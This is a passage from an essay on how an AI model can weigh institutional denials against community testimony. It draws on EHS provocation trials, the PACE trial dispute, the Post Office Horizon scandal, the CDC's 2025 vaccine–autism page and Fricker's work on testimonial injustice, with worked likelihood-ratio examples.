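Sufferers' organisations also objected that travelling to the laboratory was stressful and that researchers often tested people with signals they didn't claim to react to. Van Moorselaar, Slottje and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of personalised exposure on self-rated electromagnetic hypersensitivity and sensibility*, designed a trial to address these complaints. A Dutch sufferers' organisation advised them on the equipment. They took portable transmitters to 42 people, nearly all in their own homes, and let each choose the signal, its strength and its duration. In the open test, 40 of the 42 reacted. Those 40 then went through ten blinded rounds each and were right 48% of the time.

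Two of the 40 people got eight out of ten, and we would expect about two to score that well if everyone were guessing. One of them took ten more rounds and got six right, and the other declined a retest.

How much a failed test shows about one person depends on how sensitive that person is supposed to be. Someone who could detect the signal 90% of the time would score below eight in only about 7% of tests, while someone guessing would do so in about 95%. A score below eight is therefore about 13 times as likely from someone guessing as from someone with that ability. It is only about 1.1 times as likely from someone guessing as from someone who is right 60% of the time, so ten rounds reveal very little about whether a person has this weaker ability. The group result provides more evidence. If all 40 people had been right 60% of the time, they would have given about 240 correct answers out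 of 400, well above the actual 48%. A few weakly sensitive people could still go unnoticed among the rest.

*The effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields exposure on human self-reported symptoms* (Bosch-Capblanch, Esu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the experiments for WHO. It originally counted 41 studies with 2,874 participants, and a later correction reduced the number of studies to 40. Germany's radiation protection office (BfS) sets out the corrected results in its assessment, *Spotlight on The effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields exposure* (2024). None of the ten comparisons showed a significant effect on headaches, sleep or combined symptoms, and every estimate was below 0.2 standard deviations. The reviewers had high confidence in three comparisons, moderate confidence in four, and low or very low confidence in three.

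In *The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging*, proponents of the condition object that these trials rely on what participants feel, and they want biological measurements. But the trials tested the claim that people feel the effects within minutes, and the same participants readily reported symptoms in the open sessions. A better objection is that the trials cover only short exposures. De Vocht and Röösli accept this and reply that observational studies of long-term exposure have found no association either, though with less certainty. Röösli also co-wrote the WHO review, so the two papers are not independent, but the Essex and Dutch trials came from separate teams.

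An assistant can therefore be confident that weak fields don't cause the symptoms that come on within minutes, and should be less confident about exposure over many years. The symptoms could instead come from a *nocebo* effect, in which expecting harm produces them. Or people may already have symptoms and settle on electromagnetic fields as the explanation, which *Chicken or egg* calls an attribution effect. De Vocht and Röösli think recent work favours attribution. If they are right, an assistant that only corrected these people's theory about Wi-Fi would leave some of them with an undiagnosed illness.

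### ME/CFS and the PACE trial

Myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), is a disabling illness of unknown cause that exertion typically makes worse. Many patients said that a standard treatment, graded exercise therapy, had harmed them. NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, defines this therapy as finding a level of activity the patient can manage and then increasing it in fixed steps. The theory is that inactivity has left patients unfit and that avoiding activity keeps them ill.

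The PACE trial, published in 2011, tested this therapy on 641 adults at six British clinics. Everyone received specialist medical care. One group received only that, while the others also had up to 15 sessions of graded exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) aimed at patients' fears and beliefs about activity, or pacing, which means staying within one's limits. According to the investigators' own account, *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial*, they worked with the patient charity Action for ME to add pacing, which its members had rated the most helpful approach.

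After a year, patients in the exercise and CBT groups reported less fatigue and better physical function than the other groups. The investigators classed about 60% of patients in each of these two groups as improved, compared with 45% of those who received medical care alone. White, Goldsmith and colleagues later reported in *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (2013) that these therapies also led to more recoveries.

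The investigators changed their definitions of improvement and recovery after publishing their protocol in 2007. In *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) calculated the results under the original definitions, using data released after a freedom of information request. The physical function scale runs from 0 to 100, and higher scores are better.

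| | Protocol of 2007 | Published reports |
|---|---|---|
| Improved: physical function | A score of at least 75, or a rise of 50% | A rise of at least 8 points |
| Improved: fatigue | At most 3 of 11 items worse than before the illness, or half as many as at the start | A fall of at least 2 points on a 33-point scale |
| **Share improved** (exercise / CBT / medical care alone) | 21% / 20% / 10% | 61% / 59% / 45% |
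| Recovered: physical function | A score of at least 85 | A score of at least 60 |
| Recovered: fatigue | At most 3 of 11 items worse than before the illness | At most 18 on the 33-point scale |
| Recovered: overall health | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| **Share recovered** (exercise / CBT / medical care alone) | 4% / 7% / 3% | 22% / 22% / 7% |

Patients had to score 65 or less for physical function to enter the trial. Someone could therefore start at 65, decline to 60 and still meet the published standard for recovery on that measure, though recovery also required other criteria.

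Three of the trial's investigators say in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* (Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder, 2019) that they changed the scoring on statistical advice and with the oversight committees' approval, before anyone analysed the data. They consider the original recovery thresholds too high and point out that even under those thresholds, recovery was about twice as common with the two therapies. The critics answer in *Response* (Wilshire and Kindlon, 2019) that the investigators treat a protocol as a preliminary plan when it is a contract.

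Part of the statistical argument is about how many comparisons to correct for. With the original definition of improvement, the comparison with medical care alone gives a p-value of 0.010 for exercise and 0.015 for CBT. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect. Researchers who make several comparisons lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to reduce the risk of being misled by chance. Wilshire and colleagues divide it by the six comparisons in the protocol, giving 0.008, which neither treatment meets, while Sharpe and colleagues would divide it by two, giving 0.025, which both meet. Whichever threshold is used, about four in five patients in the exercise and CBT groups didn't improve by the original definition.

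It is less clear whether the patients who rated themselves better were in fact healthier. They knew which treatment they were receiving, and the exercise group's manual described its treatment as among the most effective therapies known. Sharpe and colleagues reply that patients found pacing at least as credible before treatment, yet pacing did worst. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the effect of what patients later heard from therapists or read in the manuals. The more objective measures showed little improvement. After a year, the exercise group could walk about 30 metres farther in six minutes than the group that received only medical care, but Wilshire and colleagues found no significant effect of treatment on fitness, lost working days or benefit claims.

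The patients themselves said that exercise had made them worse, and the trial's evidence on this is mixed. Serious adverse events, such as hospital admissions, affected 8% of the exercise group and 4% of the group given medical care alone. But *A scoping review of 'Pacing' for management of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* reports that physical function worsened in 11% of the exercise group, compared with 18% under medical care alone and 25% with pacing. These figures are evidence against the idea that graded exercise, as the trial delivered it, harmed most patients.

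An average benefit in a trial doesn't show that the patients who reported harm were mistaken. Suppose exercise raises physical function by 8 points in 80% of patients and lowers it by 15 in the other 20% (invented numbers). The average is a gain of 3.4 points, so a trial would report a benefit even though one patient in five got considerably worse. The patients' reports are also compatible with both explanations that Sharpe and colleagues suggest: that the patients who answer surveys may differ from those in the trial, or that clinics elsewhere may have increased activity too quickly.

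The trial may also have been poorly equipped to detect the problem. Patients describe *post-exertional malaise*, a worsening of symptoms that often begins hours or days after slight exertion and lasts abnormally long. *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature*, a critique of the trial, points out that the protocol defined it only as "feeling ill after exertion", which would fit almost anyone after hard enough exercise. The trial's main entry criteria required fatigue but not this delayed reaction, so some participants may not have had it.

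In 2021 NICE reversed its 2007 guideline on ME/CFS, which had recommended CBT and graded exercise therapy. Under the new guideline, as quoted by Action for ME, clinicians should not offer any programme with fixed increases in activity, or any exercise therapy as a cure. NICE had reviewed patients' experiences as a separate question from clinical effectiveness (*Non Pharmacological interventions for people with ME/CFS*, 2021). In a letter to the health department, NICE (2021) explained that patients' criticisms had also led it to describe CBT in the draft as support, not as a treatment or cure.

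*Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence* criticises how NICE reached what the paper calls a U-turn. According to Disability Talk's *CHRONIC FATIGUE GUIDELINES SCRAP ME EXERCISE THERAPY ADVICE* (2021), Peter White, one of the trial's leaders, objected that a major review by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, had found graded exercise helpful.

An assistant that treated the guideline as complete vindication of the patients would again be merging separate claims. There is good evidence that many patients felt worse after graded exercise. It is also documented, and accepted by both sides, that the investigators changed their thresholds. It is still uncertain whether graded exercise causes lasting harm, and in whom. The guideline doesn't settle what causes ME/CFS, and neither would a successful therapy, since Sharpe and colleagues note that similar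 treatments reduce fatigue in multiple sclerosis, which has a known physical basis. The threshold changes made the therapies look better, but showing that the investigators intended this would take evidence about their deliberations. How much risk of harm to accept for a modest average benefit is a value judgement, and patients who have relapsed deserve a hearing on it.

### Where each side's knowledge ran out

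People with electromagnetic hypersensitivity were right that they were ill and, on the best evidence, wrong about why. They couldn't tell from their symptoms whether a transmitter was on. In the ME/CFS dispute, the institutions made mistakes about the experience itself. The investigators adopted a standard of recovery that patients could meet while still ill enough to join the trial, and recorded a delayed collapse as feeling ill after exertion. Talking with patients could have exposed both problems, and statistical skill would not have made up for failing to do so.

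An assistant shouldn't turn this into a rule that communities are right about experiences and institutions are right about causes. Patients who notice the same collapse two days after every long walk have some evidence about its cause, because they have repeated the comparison many times, though this evidence is weaker than a blinded trial. Institutions can also be wrong about causes, and the theory behind graded exercise may be an example.

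### Standpoint theory

In philosophy, *standpoint theory* offers a more general account of why people outside an institution may know things that those inside it don't. It holds that a person's position in society affects what they can learn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea to Hegel and Marx. Marxists argued that workers had a better starting point than factory owners for understanding capitalism. Feminist philosophers extended the argument to people at the margins of society, who may gain a "double vision" because they have to understand the dominant group's world as well as their own.

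The theory's central claim is more limited than its critics sometimes suppose. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) describes it as the claim that oppressed people have an advantage in understanding how oppression works, including its causes and what it is like. They tend to have more informative experiences of it, stronger reasons to study it, and contact with others who have studied it. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, distinguishes the advantage of merely occupying a social position from that of having a *standpoint*, which people have to achieve. Many standpoint theorists think people do so by examining their experiences together. On that view, living on Noreen's road doesn't by itself give a resident special insight, but thirty households there may gain some by comparing diaries and testing their explanations.

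The main objection to standpoint epistemology concerns how anyone could establish that one standpoint is better than another. Cormick (2022) discusses three problems in *Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness*. If we rely on the marginalised group's own standpoint to show that it is better, the argument is circular. If we rely on a neutral standard, we contradict the view, held by some standpoint theorists, that no such standard exists. And if one does exist, we could apply it directly to the evidence and wouldn't need the theory.

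A good reply is to give up the claim that justification depends on social position and keep the claim about access to evidence. We can then judge whether a claim is true by ordinary standards, which avoids the circularity. The theory is still useful because we can apply those standards only to evidence that someone has thought to collect. A researcher who had never heard of post-exertional malaise might measure patients an hour after exercise and find nothing wrong. Once patients have reported that their symptoms are delayed, anyone can check by measuring again two days later. Similarly, *A qualitative approach to experiential knowledge identified in focus groups* describes discussions with sufferers of electromagnetic hypersensitivity to help design a provocation test.

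This version of the theory supports asking Noreen's neighbours detailed questions, but not deferring to their conclusions. They may well know that the department returns calls from the new estate across the river and ignores calls from their road, which an outsider would have to study phone records to find out. But they can't learn which chemicals are in the water just by living on the road.

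## Judging how far an institution's account can be relied on

Noreen needs to hear from someone who has tested the water, and so far only the county health department has. The department's denial of the residents' claim should reassure her only if it would probably have given a different answer had the claim been true.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose an assistant starts 30% confident that there is solvent in the wells (the numbers are again invented). A careful department with nothing to lose might deny a true claim 20% of the time, when its samples miss the solvent, and deny a false claim 95% of the time. Its denial has a likelihood ratio of 20/95, or 0.21, so the assistant's confidence falls from 30% to about 8%.

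The metal-plating works has more at stake, so it might deny a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.92, and a denial lowers belief in the claim only slightly, to 28%.

| | Careful department | Metal-plating works |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of denying a true claim | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of denying a false claim | 95% | 98% |
| Likelihood ratio of a denial | 0.21 | 0.92 |
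| Belief after a denial, starting from 30% | 8% | 28% |
| Likelihood ratio if no denial comes | 16 | 5 |
| Belief if no denial comes | 87% | 68% |

The works and the department would deny a false claim about equally often, so their denials differ in weight almost entirely because of how readily each would deny a true one. The works' interest is not evidence that the residents are right. Its denial should still lower the assistant's belief in their claim a little, and an assistant would be wrong to become more suspicious because a company had denied something.

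An institution that denies almost every complaint can still have a mostly accurate record. If only 5% of the complaints against the works were valid, about 95% of its denials would be correct, even if it denied nine out of ten valid complaints. The informative part of its record is how it first responded to the complaints that later proved valid.

A denial from a department with no interest in the outcome would still be uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1, if the department had never sampled a well. Further denials add evidence only if they have their own basis. A denial from a state agency that took its own samples, with the same error rates as the careful department, would lower the 8% to about 2%.

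### Tests for experts and for consensus

Nobody can look up how often a health department would deny a true claim, so an assistant has to estimate it from indirect signs. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when two experts disagree: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with them, ratings from qualified judges (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

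Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson has about which expert to trust. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still look up on the predicted day and see whether there is an eclipse. Arguments are harder to use, because a layperson can't check the technical premises, but they may notice that one expert answers the other's objections and the other doesn't reply. This is weaker evidence, since a quick debater can be wrong. Goldman is also wary of relying on how many people agree. If a guru's followers would believe whatever he told them, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right.

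In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) turned similar ideas into practical checks that she argues someone with an ordinary secondary education and web access can carry out. She ranks leading researchers on the question highest in expertise and scientists from unrelated fields well below them, so a prize-winning physicist has little authority on toxicology. She then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or misleading quotation, and of irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review. Another bad sign is repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. This last check is particularly useful to outsiders, who can see whether a reply exists even if they can't judge its quality.

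If the experts who pass these checks agree, Anderson thinks laypeople should accept what they agree on. But people can agree for reasons other than knowledge. They may share an employer or a prejudice, or may be using the same words for different things. Boaz Miller (2013), in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?*, sets out three conditions that make knowledge the best explanation of a consensus:

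- The parties use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms.
- Several different lines of evidence appear to support the conclusion.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, for instance in their politics and in who pays them.

A finding that the wells are clean would meet these conditions fairly well if the county, a university and a laboratory hired by the residents all reached it using the same detection limit, and if water samples and a groundwater map both supported it. Agreement among three county offices would provide less assurance.

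In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that scientific agreement deserves trust because scientists study the world closely and because other scientists, with different backgrounds and assumptions, try to find fault with their claims before accepting them. She doesn't think that any single scientific method guarantees the truth. The process works less well when the critics are too alike or ignore some of the evidence. For example, women had reported depression on the pill for decades, but many researchers gave these reports little weight. In 2016 a study of more than a million Danish women found an association between hormonal contraception and depression. For Oreskes, a scientific body's statement deserves much less trust if it hasn't been through this scrutiny.

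### The case for deferring almost completely

An assistant that applies all these tests will sometimes overrule an institution that was right. In *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski (2012) defends preemption, in which an authority's word replaces our own reasons. She argues that if we have good reason to think someone is more likely than we are to be right, we will do better by believing what they believe than by working it out ourselves.

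Suppose an expert gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and a layperson 65%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the expert is right 83% of the time. A layperson who overrules the expert will therefore usually be wrong, however convincing their reasons seem.

The calculation assumes that the expert is equally reliable on every question. Suppose instead that a tenth of the questions concern the expert's own conduct, and the expert gets only 40% of those right. To average 90% overall, the expert must get about 96% of the rest right. A layperson who relied on their own judgement for just the questions about the expert's conduct would raise their overall accuracy from 90% to 92.5%. But whenever they mistook an ordinary question for one of these, their chance of being right would drop from 96% to 65%. Their overall accuracy improves only if more than about 55% of the questions they pick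 out really do concern the expert's conduct. The case against complete deference therefore depends on being right more often than not when judging that an institution is in a position where it tends to err.

Jennifer Lackey (2018) objects in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that preemption leaves believers without the means to notice such situations. A believer who has set aside all their own reasons has none left for objecting when a trusted pastor tells them that women are inferior to men. Lackey suggests treating experts as advisers, whose word is evidence for us to weigh. Zagzebski can answer that we choose our authorities by careful reflection and can withdraw our trust. That is reasonable, but we need reasons to withdraw it, and often the best one is that the authority has said something we have strong grounds to think false.

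Neil Levy makes a more practical case for deference in *Do Your Own Research!* (2022). He argues that laypeople who investigate expert questions themselves are more likely to lose knowledge than gain it, because they lack the training to tell a decisive objection from a trivial one. He recommends exploring a subject to understand it, while expecting the experts to be right. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022) he adds that campaigners and companies have polluted the information people depend on with imitation journals and impressive-sounding institutes, so someone using Anderson's checks may be applying them to fakes.

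An assistant has read far more toxicology than Noreen, but models can be swayed by repetition and by the order of their sources, which suggests that Levy's warning applies to them too. His argument supports deferring to what researchers in a field broadly agree on. It gives much less support for deferring to a single agency or company about its own affairs, and in the Horizon case that kind of deference sent innocent people to prison.

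### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office is a state-owned British company, and self-employed sub-postmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 it installed Horizon, a computerised accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters soon began to report shortfalls, meaning that Horizon showed more cash than their branches held. They said they had not taken the money and could not find the cause, and many suspected the software. The Post Office told them their contracts made them responsible, and many paid the difference from their savings. Helpline staff told many of them that nobody else was having the problem.

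Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions itself, so the alleged victim was also the investigator and the prosecutor.

Courts trusted the computer records partly because the law had changed. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked unless there was evidence otherwise. The relevant evidence was in technical logs that Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more data before her trial and did not get all of it. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was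 pregnant. Other defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting, often because the Post Office would then drop a charge of theft.

Each conviction made Horizon look more dependable in the next case. But the convictions relied on the same system, the same prosecutor and sometimes the same Fujitsu witness, so they were not independent confirmations. Hundreds of such convictions provide little more evidence about the software than one does. Similarly, in Goldman's example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, extra followers add no evidence that he is right.

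The Post Office knew of problems with Horizon well before it stopped defending the system. In autumn 2010, shortly before Misra's trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had produced wrong balances in dozens of branches, and noted a concern about its effect on legal cases. In July 2013 Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm hired by the Post Office, reported on defects in Horizon. That month a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence without telling courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office kept defending Horizon in public, and for years it denied that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely, although Fujitsu's staff could.

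In 2019 a group of 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, won in the High Court. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the original version was not remotely robust. He called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, and upheld three because Horizon evidence had not been essential to them. Parliament passed an Act in 2024 that quashed most of the other Horizon convictions.

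Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge who led a public inquiry, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He found that some senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the company maintained that its data was always accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The government tracks the inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard, which it updated in October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026). Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes delays in reviewing about 100 benefit fraud prosecutions that the UK's benefits department brought with the Post Office's support.

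An assistant in 2009 could not fairly have been expected to know that Horizon was faulty. Computer Weekly published the accounts of seven sub-postmasters that May, and seven people out of many thousands could have been mistaken or dishonest. But an assistant could have seen that the Post Office's denial was nearly worthless as evidence. The company had a large investment to protect, recovered money from the people it blamed, and controlled the records that could have proved it wrong. A good answer at the time would have left open the cause of the shortfalls and told a sub-postmaster which logs to ask for.

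### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

An assistant has to watch for more than institutions defending themselves against a dissenting community, as happened in the Horizon case. In November 2025, a US agency adopted much of a dissenting community's position even though the evidence was against it.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the main US public health agency. Until 19 November, its website stated that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism". That day it published a new version, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, which states that the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not evidence-based, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" now had an asterisk, and a footnote said the agency had kept the heading because of an agreement with the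 chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician, had obtained the promise before voting to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary.

CBS News reported that Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, later told The New York Times he had personally ordered the change. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) cites former CDC leaders and current officials who said the agency's career staff had no part in it.

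Some of what the CDC now argues is correct. Researchers have not tested every infant vaccine separately for a link with autism. Official reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link with the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. The research on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is observational, meaning researchers compared children whose parents had chosen whether to vaccinate them. A randomised trial would require doctors to withhold a vaccine they know protects children.

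The agency draws the wrong conclusion from these gaps. No number of studies can completely rule out a small effect, so by its standard hardly anyone could call anything harmless. But a study can show how large an effect could be at most.

*Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019) followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. It compared the rates of diagnosis in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, adjusting for age, sex, other vaccines, autism in siblings and other risk factors. The vaccinated children's rate was 0.93 times that of the unvaccinated, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. About 1% of the children had a diagnosis, so even the top of that range would mean only about two extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. The study also found no effect in children with an autistic sibling or in particular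 periods after vaccination. This matters because many parents have argued that vaccines harm only a susceptible minority, or have noticed the first signs of autism soon after a vaccination. The study did not review individual medical charts, but errors in the diagnoses could hide a large effect only if they followed a very particular pattern.

Other vaccines contain small amounts of aluminium to strengthen the immune response, and the CDC suggests that this might contribute to autism. A Danish study of more than a million children, published in July 2025, found no association between the aluminium in their vaccines and any of 50 conditions, including autism, according to Statens Serum Institut's *Large Danish Study*. The CDC cites the study but highlights a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium in one supplementary figure. That result covers one diagnosis in children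 born in only some of the study's years. The journal's editor pointed out that the secondary analyses made over 540 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about 27 of them to look significant even if aluminium had no effect.

The CDC also cites a 2010 study in which parents reported autism three times as often in boys who had received the hepatitis B vaccine in their first month. The study included only 31 autism cases, and the journal retracted it in May 2026 for "fundamental methodological flaws", according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism* (2026).

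The wider research supports the Danish findings. In December 2025 WHO released an analysis by its independent advisory committee on vaccine safety, which reviewed 31 studies from several countries, published between 2010 and August 2025, and found no causal link between vaccines and autism. The committee also examined research on aluminium going back to 1999, according to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*. *Environmental risk factors for autism* summarises an earlier meta-analysis that found no higher risk in vaccinated children. The American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering 5.6 million people in seven countries.

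This evidence fits Miller's conditions well. Researchers in different countries tested separate explanations: the MMR vaccine, a mercury-based preservative, aluminium, and the number of immune-provoking substances in the vaccines. Several of the largest studies came from the same Danish institute and national registries, so the studies are not all independent. An assistant can be most confident about MMR and somewhat less confident about vaccines that researchers have studied only in combination, but it has no good evidence of a link for any of them.

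### How scientists responded, and where the page stands

Scientific and medical bodies rejected the new wording within days. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics called the conclusion of the research "clear and unambiguous". In AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), a group of autism and disability organisations called the CDC's central statement false. These organisations also speak for people with a stake in the question, so the dispute is not simply between families and experts. Brown's *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (2026) reports that by August 2026 many paediatricians had stopped sending families to the CDC for reliable information, and some were writing their own.

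The agency edited the page again in July 2026, while the government was seeking Cassidy's support for its nominee to lead the CDC. It replaced the reference to the Senate agreement with a note that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism". The rest of the page stayed the same, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). Cassidy backed the nominee but said the page was still wrong and would frighten parents out of vaccinating their children. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, objected to the new note because researchers know a great deal about the causes of autism, which are primarily genetic. NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reported that the page also still cited the withdrawn hepatitis B study. It did so without comment,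 which is the kind of behaviour Anderson treats as a warning sign.

On 10 August 2026 President Trump ordered the government to recommend fewer vaccines for children and publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research programme had by then run for more than a year without finding evidence of a link.

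An assistant instructed to defer to the CDC would have changed its answer on vaccines and autism overnight in November 2025, when the agency changed its position, even though no new study justified it. An assistant that followed the evidence would have kept its answer and been able to explain why the agency now disagreed. The agency's change was almost no evidence about whether vaccines cause autism. Suppose there was a 95% chance that Kennedy would order the change if vaccines caused autism and a 90% chance if they did not (invented numbers). The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so someone who thought there was a 1% chance that vaccines cause autism should still think it is about 1%.

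Levy's kind of deference works better in this case than deference to a named agency. An assistant could have reached the right answer without judging a single study, by noticing that WHO's committee, the paediatricians and the autism researchers all disagreed with the CDC, and that the agency's own scientists had apparently been left out. Developers who want an assistant to respect expertise should therefore tell it to look for agreement among researchers and separate institutions, and not to treat one agency's website as the final word. Sub-postmasters could not look for such agreement, because no outside body had examined Horizon for most of the time that the Post Office was prosecuting them. The only way to judge the company's denial was to ask what it was based on.

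### A checklist

An assistant can use five questions to estimate how readily an institution would deny a true claim. The right-hand column applies them to Noreen's road.

| Question | What makes a denial worth more | What to find out about the wells |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence on this question:** has the institution examined this particular claim? | It has suitable data and methods, not just general expertise | How many wells the department sampled, when, and for which solvents |
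| **Independence:** did it reach its own conclusion? | Its specialists did the work, and nobody with power over them chose the result | Whether the department took the samples itself or relied on the works |
| **Openness to correction:** could outsiders prove it wrong? | It publishes its data, answers objections and withdraws its mistakes | Whether residents can see the laboratory reports and request another test |
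| **Interest in the outcome:** what would it lose by admitting the claim? | It would lose little, or has admitted costly mistakes before | Whether the department approved the works' waste disposal, and how it handled past complaints that proved valid |
| **Agreement across separate bodies:** who else has checked? | Other bodies with different funding and their own data agree | Whether a state agency, a university or a private laboratory has tested the road |

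The answers shouldn't be added up into a score, because a bad answer to one question can make good answers to the others irrelevant. The department may be honest, independent and open, but it has sampled only one well out of thirty, so its denial can't be more reliable than that sample. If it tested the other 29 for the right solvents and published clean results, Noreen would have good reason to believe it, even if it had been slow to return her calls.

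## Judging a community's testimony fairly

The reports from Noreen's road need the same scrutiny as the department's denial. An assistant could give the reports too little or too much weight because of who made them. Philosophers have mostly studied the mistake of giving too little weight.

### Fricker's account of testimonial injustice

Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, starts from the premise that hearers have a duty to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice about the speaker's identity makes a hearer give them less credibility than the evidence supports.

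Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. A white woman accuses Tom Robinson, a black man, of rape. Her attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been useless since a childhood accident. The jury convicts him anyway. Fricker stresses that the jurors' prejudice prevents them from believing him, so they don't privately think he is innocent.

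Undeserved doubt is not always unjust. In another of Fricker's examples, an ethicist looks a man up online and gives little weight to his opinion on ethics because she mistakes him for a medical doctor, when he is in fact a medical ethicist. On Fricker's view, her mistake does not wrong him, because prejudice played no part in it. Fricker adds that this is largely a point about terminology, and that others may call such errors a weak form of testimonial injustice.

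So an assistant that gives Noreen's report limited weight because rashes have many causes is not being unjust, even if solvent turns out to be the cause. It would be unjust if it gave the same report more weight when it came from the new estate across the river.

Jennifer Lackey argues in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) that matching credibility to the evidence can't rule out every testimonial injustice. If nobody has asked a community's residents for their diaries, an assistant can match its judgement to the little evidence it has and still treat them unfairly. It should at least point out which evidence is missing.

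### Missing words and missing testimony

Fricker's other main concept is *hermeneutical injustice*, the harm people suffer when they lack the shared concepts to make their experience understood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of sexual harassment before the term existed. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in 1974 after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted name for what had happened and gave personal reasons for leaving. The state rejected her claim. Women at Cornell began using the term "sexual harassment" the following year.

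Later philosophers pointed out that a group may have good concepts that outsiders lack. For example, patients with ME/CFS could describe their delayed collapse in detail, while the PACE trial's protocol described it only as feeling ill after exertion.

People may also have the words and choose not to use them. Kristie Dotson's *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011) distinguishes *testimonial quieting*, in which an audience fails to recognise a speaker as someone who could know, from *testimonial smothering*, in which speakers hold back because they expect the audience not to understand. Dotson discusses an essay by Cassandra Byers Harvin, a black writer. A white woman in a library asked what she was researching, and Harvin said it was raising black sons in this society. The woman asked how that was any different from raising white sons. Harvin made an excuse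 and ended the conversation.

Smothering affects how much we can learn from silence. Suppose the department points out that nobody on Noreen's road complained for two years. If the residents trusted officials, the chance of no complaints might be 5% with solvent in the water and 90% without it (invented numbers). The likelihood ratio would be about 0.06, so the silence would be strong evidence against the residents' account. If they had learned that complaining was useless, the chances might be 70% and 90%, giving a ratio of about 0.78, and the silence would be very weak evidence.

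An assistant can cause smothering too. A user who expects a lecture about trusting official sources may never mention the diary.

### Correcting for prejudice without overcorrecting

Fricker's remedy is a virtue she calls *testimonial justice*. Hearers who have it notice how their own identity and the speaker's may be affecting their judgement, and they adjust how much credibility they give the speaker to cancel the effect of prejudice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a speaker struggles because shared concepts are lacking, Fricker's good hearer listens for longer and looks for other evidence. If there is no time for that, the hearer should keep an open mind.

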